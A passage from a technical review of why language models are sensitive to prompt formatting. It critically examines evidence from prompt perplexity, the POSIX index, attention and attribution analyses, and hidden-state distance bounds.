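The researchers also asked the models to translate single words, and measured success by the log-likelihood of the correct translation. For OPT 175B, the correlations between prompt perplexity and this score were between −0.44 and −0.48 in all nine languages. Part of the correlation came from punctuation, because prompts that put quotation marks around the words had both lower perplexity and better results. The correlations weakened to between −0.28 and −0.38 among prompts with quotation marks, and were weaker still among prompts without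 them. An opening quotation mark at the end of a prompt also signals that a word comes next, which could raise the probability of the correct translation however familiar the prompt is.

Gonen and colleagues then used the hypothesis to choose prompts. The three prompts with the lowest perplexity beat the handwritten ones by an average of 1.8 accuracy points with OPT 175B and 2.3 with Bloom. On AG News, however, they did 12.5 points worse with Bloom, despite the negative correlation between perplexity and accuracy there. On average across classification tasks, OPT 175B and Bloom shared 7.1 of their ten lowest-perplexity prompts but only 3.1 of their ten most accurate. Perplexity therefore can't explain much of why different models do best with different prompts.

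### Later tests

In *The language of prompting*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) tested the hypothesis with more controlled prompts. They wrote 550 by hand, changing one property at a time, such as the tense, the verb "may" or "must", or a single noun. They ran five open models, from the OPT and LLaMA families, on six datasets. Of the 30 rank correlations between perplexity and accuracy, 15 were positive and 15 negative. Both studies include OPT 30B on film reviews, with a rank correlation of 0.22 in the earlier study and −0.37 in this one. So even for one model and one dataset, the sign of the correlation can depend on which prompts the researchers compare.

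Leidinger and colleagues also correlated accuracy with word frequency, the number of meanings a word has, and prompt length, but none of these had a consistent effect either. An instruction-tuned version of OPT 30B classified 88.8% of film reviews correctly when the prompt used the word "review" and 92.9% when it used "appraisal", although "review" was the usual word in the model's instruction-tuning data.

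A correlation over a whole dataset may also not hold for individual questions. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) took requests of the kind users send to chatbots, wrote ten paraphrases of each, and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the replies. For the Llama 2 chat models, the correlation between perplexity and quality was weaker than 0.3 on about 45% of requests. Across all requests, positive and negative correlations were almost equally common. With only 11 wordings per request, a correlation has to exceed about 0.6 to be distinguishable from chance, so the nearly even split between positive and negative correlations is better evidence than any single value.

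They also tried Min-K% Prob, the average log-likelihood of a text's least expected tokens, which other researchers developed to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. This is a more direct test of familiarity, but its correlations with quality were weak and not statistically significant.

In a more recent study, *Adam's Law*, Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) found support for a version of the hypothesis that replaces perplexity with the geometric mean of how often a prompt's words occur in public text. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite grade-school mathematics problems in more common and rarer words, and kept 738 pairs that three annotators agreed had the same meaning. The more common wording raised accuracy by about 8 points in each of three models: from 63.6% to 71.5% for DeepSeek-V3, from 60.7% to 68.7% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 80.5% to 88.8% for Llama-3.3-70B.

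Length can't explain these gains, because the two versions averaged 25.9 and 25.3 words. But the instruction for the rarer version also asked for "more complex words", so the experiment changed difficulty along with frequency. It also changed the wording of the problem itself, whereas Leidinger and colleagues changed only the instruction around it. An unusual word for a quantity may make a problem harder to understand, which differs from the effect of a colon or a line break.

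### What perplexity may stand in for

Perplexity depends on several things besides resemblance to the training data, including length. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?*, found that a short, fluent Chinese sentence had a perplexity of 17.21, and that putting a long string of nonsense in front of it lowered this to 5.85. The nonsense repeated itself, which makes much of it easy to predict. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) gives similar examples scored with OLMo2-13B. The perplexity of a text made up of repetitions was among the lowest, while a well-formed sentence with the word "carrot" in an unusual place had the highest.

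The pilot experiment in the 2022 study of Chinese prompts reduced the effect of length by using inputs of 14 or 15 words and templates of similar length. A RoBERTa model, which fills in missing words, classified shopping reviews with 73% accuracy when the template was about being "pleased" (perplexity 14) and 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, when the template was "yellow/green black" (perplexity 29). This is weak evidence that familiarity helps, because the second template is also irrelevant to the task. Gonen and colleagues instead repeated their analysis with prompt length in place of perplexity. They found only weak positive correlations, almost none significant, so length alone doesn't explain their main result.

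Tokenisation is harder to rule out. A word with a probability of 0.01 has a perplexity of 100 if it is a single token. If the tokeniser splits it into three pieces and the last two are certain once the first is known, the word's total probability is still 0.01, but its perplexity is only 4.6, because perplexity averages over the three tokens. Writing "ANSWER" instead of "Answer" can change how the word is split, and so change the prompt's perplexity even if its total probability stays the same. Neither Gonen and colleagues nor Leidinger and colleagues separate this effect from that of familiarity.

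The correlation between perplexity and success also depends on how success is measured. When the measure is the log-likelihood of the correct answer, as in the translation experiments, both correlated quantities come from the same model's probabilities. For OPT 175B on offensive tweets, perplexity had a correlation of −0.19 with the log-likelihood of the correct label, but 0.18 with accuracy. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026), which studies compressed models, not prompts, reports a correlation between perplexity and accuracy of 0.77 on HellaSwag, where the answer text is scored, and 0.20 on BoolQ, where a single token decides the answer.

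### POSIX: how much a reply's likelihood changes

Prompt perplexity ignores the reply. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, take the opposite approach and measure how much the probability of a reply changes when an equivalent prompt replaces the one that produced it. Let $x_1, \ldots, x_N$ be equivalent prompts, $y_j$ the model's reply to $x_j$, and $L_j$ the number of tokens in that reply. Replacing $x_j$ with $x_i$ changes the reply's log-likelihood per token by:

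$$d_{ij} = \frac{|\log P(y_j \mid x_i) - \log P(y_j \mid x_j)|}{L_j}$$

The sensitivity for one set of prompts, $\psi$, is the average of $d_{ij}$ over all $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs of different prompts.

POSIX, short for "prompt sensitivity index", is the average of $\psi$ over a dataset. Take two prompts about the largest planet, with invented probabilities.

| Reply | Tokens | Probability after prompt 1 | Probability after prompt 2 |
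|---|---|---|---|
| "Jupiter." (reply to prompt 1) | 2 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| "The largest planet is Jupiter." (reply to prompt 2) | 6 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

For "Jupiter.", the log-likelihood changes by |log 0.15 − log 0.60| = 1.39, or 0.69 per token. For the longer reply, it changes by |log 0.02 − log 0.40| = 3.00, or 0.50 per token. Two prompts make two ordered pairs, so $\psi$ = (0.69 + 0.50)/2 = 0.60. Both replies are correct, so a benchmark would show no format sensitivity. Conversely, a model that gives the same wrong answer with the same probability after every prompt has a $\psi$ of zero.

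The index can also rise when the text of the reply doesn't change. If both prompts produced "Jupiter.", with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, $\psi$ would be 0.20. Chatterjee and colleagues designed the index to reflect changes in confidence, as well as the number of different replies, how evenly they are distributed, and how much they differ in meaning.

They tested eight open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions. Each question had 20 paraphrases and 20 variants that each used a new template built from the grammar of Sclar and colleagues. These are the results for the four instruction-tuned models.

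| Model | MMLU, templates | MMLU, paraphrases | Alpaca, templates | Alpaca, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.05 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.46 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 7B | 1.50 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.63 |

A value of 1.05 means that changing the template typically raised or lowered the per-token probability of a reply by a factor of about 2.9. Templates mattered most for multiple-choice questions, while paraphrases mattered most for open-ended ones. The multiple-choice replies were only five tokens long, so a change in how the model introduces or punctuates its answer could account for a large part of the score.

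Adding one worked example to the prompt lowered the index for MMLU templates from 1.22 to 0.20 in the base version of Mistral 7B, but only from 1.46 to 1.39 in the instruction-tuned version. More examples usually had little further effect. For paraphrases of open-ended questions, all four instruction-tuned models had a higher index than their base versions. Their replies may not have changed more in meaning, however. A model that concentrates its probability on one phrasing gives every other phrasing a very low probability, which makes the changes in log-likelihood large.

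POSIX requires the model's log-likelihoods, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of prompts, reaching 420 per question for 21 prompts. It can detect changes that accuracy misses, but it doesn't explain them any better than accuracy does. A difference between $P(y \mid x_1)$ and $P(y \mid x_2)$ is a finer measurement of format sensitivity, so using it to explain why a model changed its answer would be circular.

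Some studies therefore treat the likelihood of the reply as an outcome to be explained by other factors. Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, added a single word to the end of 900 questions and limited the models to one-token answers. An irrelevant word such as "banana" lowered Gemma-2-2B's accuracy from 24.4% to 15.7%. In regressions that controlled for the length of the question and the rarity of the correct answer, more insulting words were associated with higher entropy, meaning that the open models spread their probability over more possible answers. Yet perplexity, another common measure of uncertainty, was slightly lower for the answers they gave on two of the three benchmarks. When the models could answer freely, the effects on accuracy were smaller and mostly not significant.

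### Which tokens carry the difference

A single perplexity for a whole prompt doesn't show which parts are unexpected. Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) break perplexity down by token in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, using minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in only one or a few words. One prompt labels "Katherine can't help herself" as grammatical and "Katherine can't help himself" as ungrammatical, and a second prompt swaps the sentences. A model passes if the correctly labelled prompt has the lower perplexity. The words that differ, "herself" and "himself", are the pivotal tokens, and if the model is right for the right reason, they should account for most of the difference in perplexity between the prompts.

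The perplexity of a single token is one divided by its probability. The researchers match each token with the same token in the other prompt, take the absolute difference in perplexity, and compute the pivotal tokens' share of the total:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{k \in \text{pivotal}} |\text{PPL}_1(k) - \text{PPL}_2(k)|}{\sum_{\text{all } k} |\text{PPL}_1(k) - \text{PPL}_2(k)|}$$

They chose perplexity over log-likelihood because perplexity magnifies changes in very improbable tokens. An invented example with one pivotal token shows how much this choice matters.

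| Token | Probability, prompt 1 | Probability, prompt 2 | Difference in perplexity | Difference in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal word | 0.01 | 0.002 | 400 | 1.61 |
| Another word | 0.5 | 0.1 | 8 | 1.61 |
| Full stop | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.75 | 1.39 |

The pivotal word carries 97% of the difference in perplexity but only 35% of the difference in log-likelihood.

Prins and colleagues tested four open base models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on grammar, ambiguity, stereotypes and a control task with nonsense words. Accuracy did not correlate with the share of the log-likelihood difference that came from the pivotal tokens. On some tasks, the models were highly accurate even though much of the difference came from other tokens. The researchers conclude that models rely partly on cues other than the linguistically relevant ones, and that benchmark accuracy overstates their linguistic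 skill.

Their most striking figure, that pivotal tokens explain at most about 50% of the difference on the grammar and stereotype tasks, is weaker evidence than it seems. It comes from a second metric, which averages the shares of the pivotal tokens and subtracts the median share of all tokens. A pair such as "herself" and "himself" has two pivotal tokens, whose shares can add up to at most 100%, so their average can't exceed 50% even if they explain everything. In the control task, a single real word among nonsense words accounted for most of the difference by the simple share, yet the second metric showed the same ceiling, peaking at 50 to 60%.

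A difference in other tokens isn't proof of a wrong reason either. Each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it, so replacing one word can legitimately change how expected the rest of the sentence is. The full stop, which accounted for part of the difference on several tasks, becomes less likely if the new word makes a longer sentence more natural. The method also requires a clear hypothesis about which tokens should matter. This is easy to form for "herself" and "himself", but harder for a stereotype that depends on the whole sentence, or for two prompt formats whose separators should make no difference.

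## Evidence from attention and input attribution

To find out which parts of a prompt the answer depends on, researchers either read the model's attention weights or calculate attribution scores, which estimate how much each input token affects the output. Per-token perplexity measures only how unexpected each token is, and even a highly predictable token, such as a colon, can change the answer.

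### Three ways to score a token

An attention head computes three vectors from the hidden state at each position: a query, a key and a value. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ depends on how well the query at $i$ matches the key at $j$:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \leq i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $q_i \cdot k_j$ is the dot product of the query and the key, and $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. The formula is a softmax, so the weights at position $i$ add up to 1. The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum to the rest of the model.

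A token's effect on the output depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight, so a large weight doesn't guarantee a large effect. Suppose a head gives a colon a weight of 0.9 and the word "planet" a weight of 0.1. If, at full weight, the colon's value vector would raise the logit of the right answer by 0.1 and that of "planet" by 4, their contributions are 0.09 and 0.40, so "planet" contributes over four times as much as the colon even though it gets a ninth of the attention.

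Gradient saliency measures how quickly the output changes when a token's input vector changes slightly. If $M(y \mid x)$ is the logit of output token $y$ after prompt $x$, the saliency of input token $x_i$ is the size of the gradient:

$$S(x_i) = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} M(y \mid x) \rVert$$

In feature ablation, the researcher removes or replaces the token and runs the model again:

$$\Delta_i = M(y \mid x) - M(y \mid x_{-i})$$

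| Method | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | How much of a token position's value vector a head copies | Ignores what the vector contains and what other heads do |
| Gradient saliency | The effect of a very small change to the token's vector | May not predict the effect of deleting the token |
| Feature ablation | The effect of removing or replacing the token | Misses information that the prompt repeats elsewhere, and may create an unnatural prompt |

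### The separator between worked examples

The main study to connect format sensitivity with attention is *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It put worked examples and a question in one user message and varied only the separator between the examples, testing the line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols. The table gives the gap in percentage points between the best and worst separator for instruction-tuned models.

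| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.0 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | – | – |

The paper's summary gives a spread of 23.5 for Qwen on MMLU, but the full results include a lower score with the dollar sign, which makes the spread 25.0. The larger Llama model was slightly steadier than the smaller one on MMLU and ARC but less steady on CommonsenseQA, so model size had no consistent effect.

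One or two bad separators produce some of the largest accuracy gaps. Gemma scored 65.0% on CommonsenseQA with a question mark and between 79.0% and 81.4% with every other separator. GPT-4o scored 33.0% on MMLU with a question mark and 48.9% with a colon, but its scores with the other 28 separators still spanned about 18 points. The researchers could not get log-likelihoods for GPT-4o, so they instead scored its written replies with a text pattern, after an earlier pattern had parsed them incorrectly. Some of its lowest scores may therefore reflect replies that the new pattern could not parse.

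The scoring method may also explain why the spreads on ARC are so small. Qwen2.5-7B scored about 48% on ARC with every separator, closer to the average Lee and colleagues found there for answer-text scoring than to their average for letter scoring. If the evaluation software scored answer texts on ARC and letters on MMLU, the difference between the benchmarks would come partly from the scoring method.

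Su and colleagues also state that changing the separator can put any model in the lead. Their full MMLU results only partly support this for the three smaller models. When all three use the same separator, Qwen leads with 25 of the 30 separators and Gemma with five, while Llama never leads.

One test replaced the labels of bank customers' requests with meaningless ones such as "class_00", so that the model had to learn them from the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy varied between about 20% and 80% depending on whether a space or a line break separated the examples. The separator still mattered when the number of examples rose from two to ten.

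### What the lookup test measured

Su and colleagues looked for a cause using a task in which the prompt lists keys with their values and the model must return the value of one key. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. When a line break replaced a space, the target key's attention scores rose by 25% relative to the average for the other keys. The difference was highly significant, and the researchers concluded that a good separator steers the model's attention towards the relevant part of the prompt.

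According to the paper's appendix, these scores come from the feature-ablation method in Captum, a software library for attribution. The method replaces parts of the input and measures how much the output changes, so the scores are not attention weights. The experiment shows that the output depended more on the target key when line breaks separated the examples, but not that any attention head gave the key more weight.

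The result also largely repeats the accuracy figures, because a model cannot reliably return the right value without using the key that identifies it. Any separator that makes correct answers more common should therefore raise the key's ablation score, whether or not it works through attention. Comparing only prompts that the model answered correctly with both separators would remove part of this overlap.

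### Naming the separator

If a model fails because it doesn't detect where one example ends and the next begins, then adding a line to the prompt that names the character separating the examples should help. When Su and colleagues added such a line, average accuracy over the 30 separators rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, but the spread in accuracy across separators did not always shrink.

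| Model and benchmark | Average, not named | Average, named | Spread, not named | Spread, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 39.8 | 42.7 | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC | 44.2 | 49.2 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 29.9 | 57.8 | 29.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 49.7 | 63.9 | 25.0 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 48.1 | 51.5 | 1.8 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CommonsenseQA | 81.7 | 83.1 | 5.1 | 2.1 |
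| Llama-3.1-70B, MMLU | 73.7 | 76.5 | 16.1 | 16.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ARC | 68.7 | 70.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, CommonsenseQA | 52.2 | 77.8 | 40.0 | 17.9 |

These figures come from the paper's full results. Its summary table swaps the row labels for MMLU and also swaps the gains of the two smaller models, which should be 2.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 14.2 for Qwen. Naming the separator generally raises the typical score, but it narrowed the spread in only five of the nine cases. For Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA, before the separator was named, accuracy with most separators was not far above the 20% expected from guessing, so the spread could widen once accuracy rose for some of them.

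The line break and the exclamation mark did best overall. Familiarity could explain the line break's success, since line breaks made up 67% of the separators researchers counted in one public instruction-tuning dataset. But familiarity doesn't explain the vertical bar's results well. Vertical bars made up 16% of the separators, yet they gave Qwen and Gemma below-average accuracy on MMLU. The dataset is not the one used to train either model, so the comparison is only a rough check.

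Fine-tuning on varied separators did not help, but the test had little chance of showing a benefit. Su and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on ordinary instruction data, once normally and once with random separators in the chat template. The MMLU spread was already only 1.2 points with normal tuning. With random separators it was 2.2 points, and the average score was slightly lower. They suggest that the training failed because the data contained no worked examples. A better test would start with a model that has a large spread or use the other training methods covered under remedies.

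### Saliency across prompts

An earlier study, *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?* (Lu, Schuff and Gurevych, 2023), used gradients to explain why some prompts give steadier answers. It kept the prompt fixed, altered words in the sentence to be classified, and defined sensitivity as the share of predictions that differ from the most common one. If eight of ten versions of a sentence give the same prediction, the sensitivity is 0.2. This allows prompts to be compared, but it measures sensitivity to changes in content, not format.

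Across six models and several types of prompt, lower sensitivity was associated with higher accuracy (correlation −0.88). The researchers then calculated gradient saliency in GPT-JT-6B, an open model that was small even for 2023. The instructions and labels around the sentence had higher average saliency than the sentence itself. When this gap was larger, predictions changed less in response to changes in the sentence (correlation −0.76 over three prompts and five datasets). This is consistent with prompts stabilizing a model's output by making it depend less on the words that vary.

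However, one of the three prompts contained the correct answer, so predictions made with it hardly ever changed. Without that prompt, Lu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.57, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.083). The two remaining prompts were a plain instruction and a version that attributed the sentence to someone called Bob and asked for Bob's opinion. The Bob version had the smaller saliency gap on all five datasets, so it should have been more sensitive on all of them, but it was on only two. Most of the remaining correlation therefore reflects differences between datasets rather than between prompts.

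### Letter casing

Capital letters provide a more direct test of attention weights, because they change a word's appearance without changing its spelling. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) wrote the correct answer in capitals or in alternating case (such as "RuNnInG") and recorded how much attention it received. The table shows results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Each cell gives accuracy, then the correct answer's share of attention. In the last two columns, the rest of the prompt is in lower case.

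| Model | Original casing | Answer in capitals | Answer in alternating case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.6%, 1.7% | 44.4%, 2.2% | 21.1%, 2.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 29.8%, 2.0% | 45.1%, 3.7% | 22.0%, 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.1%, 3.7% | 41.7%, 5.0% | 32.6%, 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.7%, 3.6% | 61.8%, 4.6% | 52.9%, 5.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.5%, 1.2% | 17.0%, 1.3% | 17.2%, 1.9% |

Capitals and alternating case both raised attention to the right answer in every model, but capitals raised accuracy while alternating case usually lowered it. In Mistral 7B, the two changes had almost the same effect on attention, yet capitals raised accuracy by 15 points and alternating case lowered it by 8. The amount of attention the right answer receives therefore can't explain accuracy by itself.

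The researchers capitalised only the correct answer, so a model could score higher just by choosing the option that looked different. The gains from capitals therefore don't show that emphasis improves reasoning. Capitalising the entire prompt is a better test of format sensitivity, and it changed MMLU-Pro accuracy by no more than 1.5 points in any of the seven models without a reasoning phase.

Dillitzer and colleagues measured attention only in the final layer, before the model wrote its reply, and added up the weights of all the tokens in the answer. Alternating case splits words into more tokens. For Llama 3, "running" is one token and "RuNnInG" is five. Some of the extra attention may therefore come from having more tokens to add up. As a control, the researchers selected sentences in which the tokenisation stayed the same, and attention still rose by 2.35 percentage points for alternating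 case and 0.54 for capitals. They describe the tokens in this control as identical to the originals, which can't be true, because identical tokens would produce identical attention weights. If only the number of tokens stayed the same, the control suggests that token count explains at most part of the effect.

The study also reports that reasoning protects models from the effects of casing, since the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Thinking and gpt-oss-20B hardly changed. But these models scored only 3.7% and 0.3% on MMLU-Pro with the original casing, far below chance. The scoring probably failed to find their answers, so the results can't show whether reasoning helps.

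### Attention sinks

Many attention heads give a large share of their attention to the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens mean. These positions, called attention sinks, can badly distort averages. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) measured how attention declines with distance. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, average attention to a token fell by 87% between distances of 5 and 95 tokens. At exactly 100 tokens it jumped to 3.7 times its level at 5, because some of the measured positions were now the first token of the text. Dangal and Shakya excluded that distance from their analysis.

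Dillitzer and colleagues dealt with sinks by excluding special tokens and the system prompt, then rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1. Rescaling can remove a distortion, but it can also hide a change. Suppose that a sink receives 80% of a head's attention and the answer receives 2% in one format, and that they receive 60% and 4% in another. The answer's weight has doubled, but after rescaling it is 10% in both formats. Studies that compare attention across formats should therefore report the weights before and after rescaling.

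### Is attention an explanation?

The objection that attention weights don't explain a model's output is older than today's language models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top. Recurrent networks read a text word by word and update a hidden state at each word. Jain and Wallace argued that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different attention weights should lead to a different prediction.

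"Attention is not Explanation" found that attention weights did not consistently match other measures of word importance, and that changing the weights did not consistently change a network's output. The rank correlation between attention and gradient saliency was 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on posts about baseball and hockey. Gradients and feature ablation agreed better with each other than either did with attention. The researchers then kept the rest of the trained network fixed and searched for very different attention weights that left the output almost unchanged. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the network gave the same positive sentiment score of 0.01 with both.

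The correlation between attention and gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65 in a simpler network that processed each word separately. This is probably because a recurrent network's hidden state at one word also contains information about neighbouring words, so attention to a position isn't the same as attention to the word there. The same is true of modern language models, because every layer mixes information between positions.

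Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence on correlations but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A network learns the parts that compute its attention weights together with the rest of the model, so weights that a researcher sets by hand, separately for each text, don't belong to any model that training would produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

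"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed several tests. The simplest gives every word equal weight and checks whether performance suffers. On a news dataset, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention hardly mattered there, so changing it could not show whether it explains the model's predictions. On a dataset for diagnosing diabetes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Another test trained the same network from eight random starting points to measure how much attention varies with the starting point alone.

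Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a rival network to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. This produced less extreme differences than changing the weights by hand. To test whether the rival's weights were as informative as the original's, they used each set in a simple model that processed every word separately. On film reviews, this model had an F1 score of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the rival's. On a dataset about anaemia, though, the rival's weights worked as well as the original ones.

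Later work found limits to this test as well. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that a rival model which must copy every prediction, including the mistakes, will tend to learn the same patterns and therefore have similar attention. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports failed attempts to train rival models with different attention weights on question answering and inference tasks. Attention may be more tightly constrained on those tasks, or the training method may simply have failed.

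The two sides partly defended different claims. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that attention weights can contain useful information about which words matter, and Jain and Wallace showed that a prediction doesn't always depend on the exact weights. Explaining format sensitivity through attention requires the stronger claim that a change in attention caused the change in the answer.

### From correlation to cause

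Dangal and Shakya tried to test causation in language models by changing attention directly. Their hypothesis was that articles, prepositions and punctuation help a model retain earlier context. They added a constant $\delta$ to the attention score of every such token before the softmax:

$$a'_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + B_j\right), \quad B_j = \begin{cases} \delta & \text{for these tokens} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

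With $\delta = 2$, attention to these tokens rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The change did not significantly help GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B. In OPT-1.3B it helped at short distances and harmed at long ones, with almost no net effect. It seemed harmful in LLaMA-3.2-3B, but that result comes from only two random samples. The researchers conclude that these tokens help through the information in their hidden states rather than the amount of attention they receive.

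The evidence for this conclusion is limited. The paper confirms the rise in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens, and the models have at most 3.2 billion parameters. It reports the outcome as a change in "degradation", which it defines with a formula for attention weights, so it isn't clear how directly this experiment measured predictions. Based on a separate test of recalling facts, the paper argues that the decline of attention with distance doesn't predict success. But at 80 tokens OPT-1.3B had lost less attention than LLaMA-3.2-1B (82% against 90%) and recalled more facts (84% against 58.5%), as one would expect if attention did matter.

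The study also inserted commas between content words, which is closer to an ordinary formatting change. In GPT-2, the commas lowered the probability of a word 80 tokens later by 0.007, while random content words lowered it by 0.029. The random words went into random places, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the comma from the effect of its position.

Attribution scores need a causal check too. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. Its scores must predict what happens when someone changes the input or the model's internal state, and training must have prepared the model for changes of that kind. Ablation can fail the second condition, because deleting a key from a list can leave a malformed prompt, and the output may change because of the malformation rather than the missing key. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought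 Reasoning* (2026) tests the first condition by removing the highest-ranked parts of a text, up to 20% of them, and measuring how far the log-likelihood of the output falls, with a steeper fall indicating a better ranking.

A removal test finds which tokens matter within one prompt, but explaining the separator study's result requires comparing two prompts. A researcher could run the lookup task with a space as the separator, where the model fails, and replace the attention weights of selected heads with those from the line-break run, leaving the value vectors unchanged. If the model then answered correctly, the difference would depend at least partly on where those heads copy from. In that case, putting the weights from the space run into the line-break run should make the model fail, and swapping the weights of other heads should change neither result. If the model answered correctly only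 when the researcher also copied the value vectors, the separator must also have changed the information stored at those positions, which attention weights can't show.

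## Evidence from hidden states: distances between prompts and probes

A separator can affect an answer only by changing the model's hidden states, because these vectors carry everything that one layer passes to the next. Researchers can measure the distance between the hidden states of two versions of a prompt, or train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the prompt from a hidden state.

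### A bound on the change in log-likelihood

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, use calculus to connect the distance between two hidden states with the change in the model's output. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states at the same layer for two versions of a prompt. Let $f(h)$ be the log-likelihood of a chosen next token, such as the correct option letter, when the rest of the model continues from $h$. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates $f$ near $h_0$ with a straight line:

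$$f(h_1) = f(h_0) + \nabla f(h_0) \cdot (h_1 - h_0) + R$$

The gradient $\nabla f(h_0)$ lists how quickly $f$ changes with each entry of the vector. $R$ is the error of the straight-line approximation, and it shrinks with the square of the distance as the two vectors approach each other. Liu and Chu assume that prompts with the same meaning are close enough to ignore it. Writing $\Delta h$ for $h_1 - h_0$ gives:

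$$f(h_1) - f(h_0) \approx \nabla f(h_0) \cdot \Delta h$$

A dot product equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between them. A cosine is never larger than 1 in size, which gives the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality:

$$|\nabla f(h_0) \cdot \Delta h| = \lVert \nabla f(h_0) \rVert \, \lVert \Delta h \rVert \, |\cos\theta| \leq \lVert \nabla f(h_0) \rVert \, \lVert \Delta h \rVert$$

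To a first approximation, the log-likelihood can change by at most the length of its gradient times the distance between the hidden states. Suppose the gradient is (0.3, 0.4), with length 0.5, and the hidden state moves by (3, 4), a distance of 5. The bound is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and the change is 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5. If the hidden state moves by (4, −3) instead, the distance and the bound stay the same, but the change is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0.

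### How far apart equivalent prompts are

Liu and Chu measured both factors in 11 open models with up to 4 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families. They combined 12 prompt templates with 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks, and used the correct option letter as the target token. In Llama-3.2-3B on ARC-Challenge, the distance between versions of a question rose from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. The gradient shrank over the same layers, but not enough to offset the larger distance, so the bound grew. The bound also grew across the layers of the other 10 models.

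For comparison, they trained ResNet-101, an image classifier, and found that it moved pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. They conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because they lack this clustering and push equivalent prompts apart.

The growth of the bound in later layers can't support this conclusion. For a given pair of prompts, the change in log-likelihood is the same whichever layer is used to bound it. If the bound holds at every layer, the smallest value limits the change, and the larger values don't limit it any further.

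A large bound also allows a large change but doesn't make one likely. With a gradient of length 0.1 and a distance of 70, the bound is 7, enough for the probability to change by a factor of about 1,100. But two random directions in a space of 3,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, which would make the change only 0.13. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* gives an empirical reason for caution, finding that small edits to a prompt greatly changed the joint effects of its words even when the output stayed the same.

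A distance of 70 is also large for a straight-line approximation. If the correct letter has a probability of 50%, its log-likelihood is −0.69 and can rise by at most 0.69, even if the gradient predicts a larger increase. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors and plan to add second-order terms. A simpler check would be to compare the predicted change, $\nabla f(h_0) \cdot \Delta h$, with the actual change for each pair of prompts.

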